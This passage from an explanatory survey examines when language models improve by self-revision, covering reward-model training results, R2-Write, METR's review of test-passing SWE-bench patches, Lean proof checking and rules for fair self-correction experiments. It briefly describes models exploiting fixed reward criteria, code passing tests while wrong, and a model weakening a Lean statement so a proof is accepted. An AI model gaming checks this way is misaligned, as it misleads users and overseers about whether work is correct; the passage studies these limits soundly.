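|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked against answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by the reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
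| Chat requests, scored by the reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checked mathematics raised the open-ended scores considerably. Part of that rise may reflect the starting model's poor scores, since it had no chat training and may simply have learned to give an orderly answer. Training on chat requests raised AlpacaEval scores about twice as much, and it improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. More checked problems didn't close the gap, as an earlier model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the copy trained on mathematics. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but also put chat training well ahead.

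These scores measure the quality of single answers, so they don't show whether the trained models became better at revising. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly by looking at what reasoning models do before they answer. It compares models with and without long reasoning on a writing benchmark and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Writing, without reasoning | Writing, with reasoning | AIME 2025, without | AIME 2025, with |
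|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2 | 71.8 | 20.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 78.2 | 79.1 | 24.6 | 73.9 |

Reasoning tripled the mathematics scores but raised the writing scores by less than a point. The scales differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but differences in how the models reasoned help explain the contrast. They often checked their answers and backtracked when doing mathematics, but when writing they mainly planned and hardly did either. The checking habits that seem to grow during training on tasks whose answers are easy to check had not carried over to writing.

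Liu and colleagues argue that training can change this habit. Whether a poem is moving has no objective answer, but a model can check a text for repetition, wrong citations or failure to address the request. They made examples in which one model drafted a text, another criticised it, and the first wrote the criticism into its reasoning as if it had found the problem itself. They kept a revision only if it raised the score.

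Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 such examples raised its writing score from 71.8 to 80.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.8. The reinforcement learning reward covered both the answer and the reasoning. A remark about a problem earned credit only if the problem was real, the proposed fix suited the criteria and the final text included that fix. Without the reward for reasoning, the score was 82.2.

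Much of the improvement didn't depend on the reflections. A version without them, trained on a stronger model's outputs and then with reinforcement learning, reached 80.2. The reflections therefore seem to add a few points, though language models supplied the criteria and the rewards.

Motwani and colleagues found a way to train on open-ended work without a stronger judge. The model writes a group of stories for the same prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. With G stories in the group, the reward for one story under a single criterion is

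reward = (number of other stories that it beats) ÷ (G − 1)

To keep the model from exploiting a fixed list of criteria, the training adds a new one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. A model's own judgement of stories can therefore be good enough for training, though not necessarily for guiding a revision.

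### Code that passes its tests and proofs that a program accepts

Coding is the most important example of a task whose check covers only part of what people want. A model can revise a program until it passes every test, but its maintainers may still reject it.

The best figures come from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check whether a model's patch (its change to the code) solves a real problem from an open-source software project. METR asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

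The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, which METR measured by having them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those. After the same adjustment, the models' average score was 24 points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did.

Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. In others, the patch broke existing code or failed to solve the original problem, so a wrong answer had passed the tests. In all these cases, a loop that revises code until the tests pass would stop too early.

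The models had one attempt and no comments from the maintainers, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The guided results in RefineBench suggest that models could fix many of the faults once a reviewer pointed them out. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks. Newer models may do better.

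Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write a project's tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may be too strict for a different solution that works just as well. In a small sample of 27 problems, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but the sample came from a benchmark that people had already screened for unfair tests.

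Formal proofs have a much stronger check. Lean is a language for writing mathematics, and a program verifies every step of a proof written in it, so a model can revise a proof until it passes. Passing shows that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that there are infinitely many primes. A correct formal statement is that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. If they write "for some n" instead, the proof is trivial, because 3 is a prime larger than 2. Lean will accept the proof because it is valid, even though it doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes.

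If an expert supplies the formal statement, writing the proof is a fully verifiable task. If the model also has to translate the statement from ordinary language, the translation needs a separate check. Revising until Lean accepts the result may even make the translation worse, because the model can get a proof accepted by making the statement easier. Locking the statement before the loop begins removes that risk, but someone still has to check that it matches the original.

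### Conditions for a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues give rules for experiments on self-correction that apply to essays as much as to puzzles. Four of them would have prevented most of the misleading results so far:

1. Keep reference answers out of the revision loop.
2. Write the first answer with all the instructions and information that the revision will have.
3. Compare the result with other methods that cost about the same.
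4. Measure the accuracy of the feedback separately from the quality of the final answer.

Not every claim has to meet all four rules. The second rule matters for a claim that a model can correct its best work, and the third for a claim that revision beats other methods. Kamoi and colleagues recommend the fourth but don't require it. They also say that researchers who report that self-correction fails should have used strong prompts for the review and should state whether they left out tools that a real user would have.

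Suppose a company claims that self-review raised the share of acceptable contract summaries from 60% to 78% on a test of 200 contracts. Its model drafted each summary, reviewed the draft against a ten-point checklist and revised it. Lawyers marked the results.

The lawyers had also marked the drafts, and the company revised only the 80 that failed. Revision fixed 36 summaries and couldn't spoil any that had passed, because the lawyers' marks served as an oracle. In a second run, the model's own review decided which drafts to revise, and the score rose from 60% to only 70%.

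Some of that gain is also suspect, because the review prompt included the checklist and the first prompt didn't. When both prompts include the checklist, 138 of the first drafts (69%) are acceptable, and revision raises this to 142 (71%). The lawyers should mark each answer without knowing whether it is a first draft or a revision.

The loop calls the model three times for each contract. With three calls, the model could instead write two drafts and choose one. If this also produces 142 acceptable summaries, the company has no evidence that revising is better than choosing.

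The model accepted 40 of the 62 unacceptable drafts. It rejected the other 22, and revision fixed 9 of them. It also rejected 14 of the 138 acceptable drafts, and revision spoiled 5 of those. The net gain is four summaries, which could easily be chance. With a perfect checker and the same rate of repair, revision would fix about 25 drafts and spoil none, and the score would reach roughly 82%, or somewhat less if the overlooked faults are harder to fix. The company would therefore probably gain more from improving the review than the revision.
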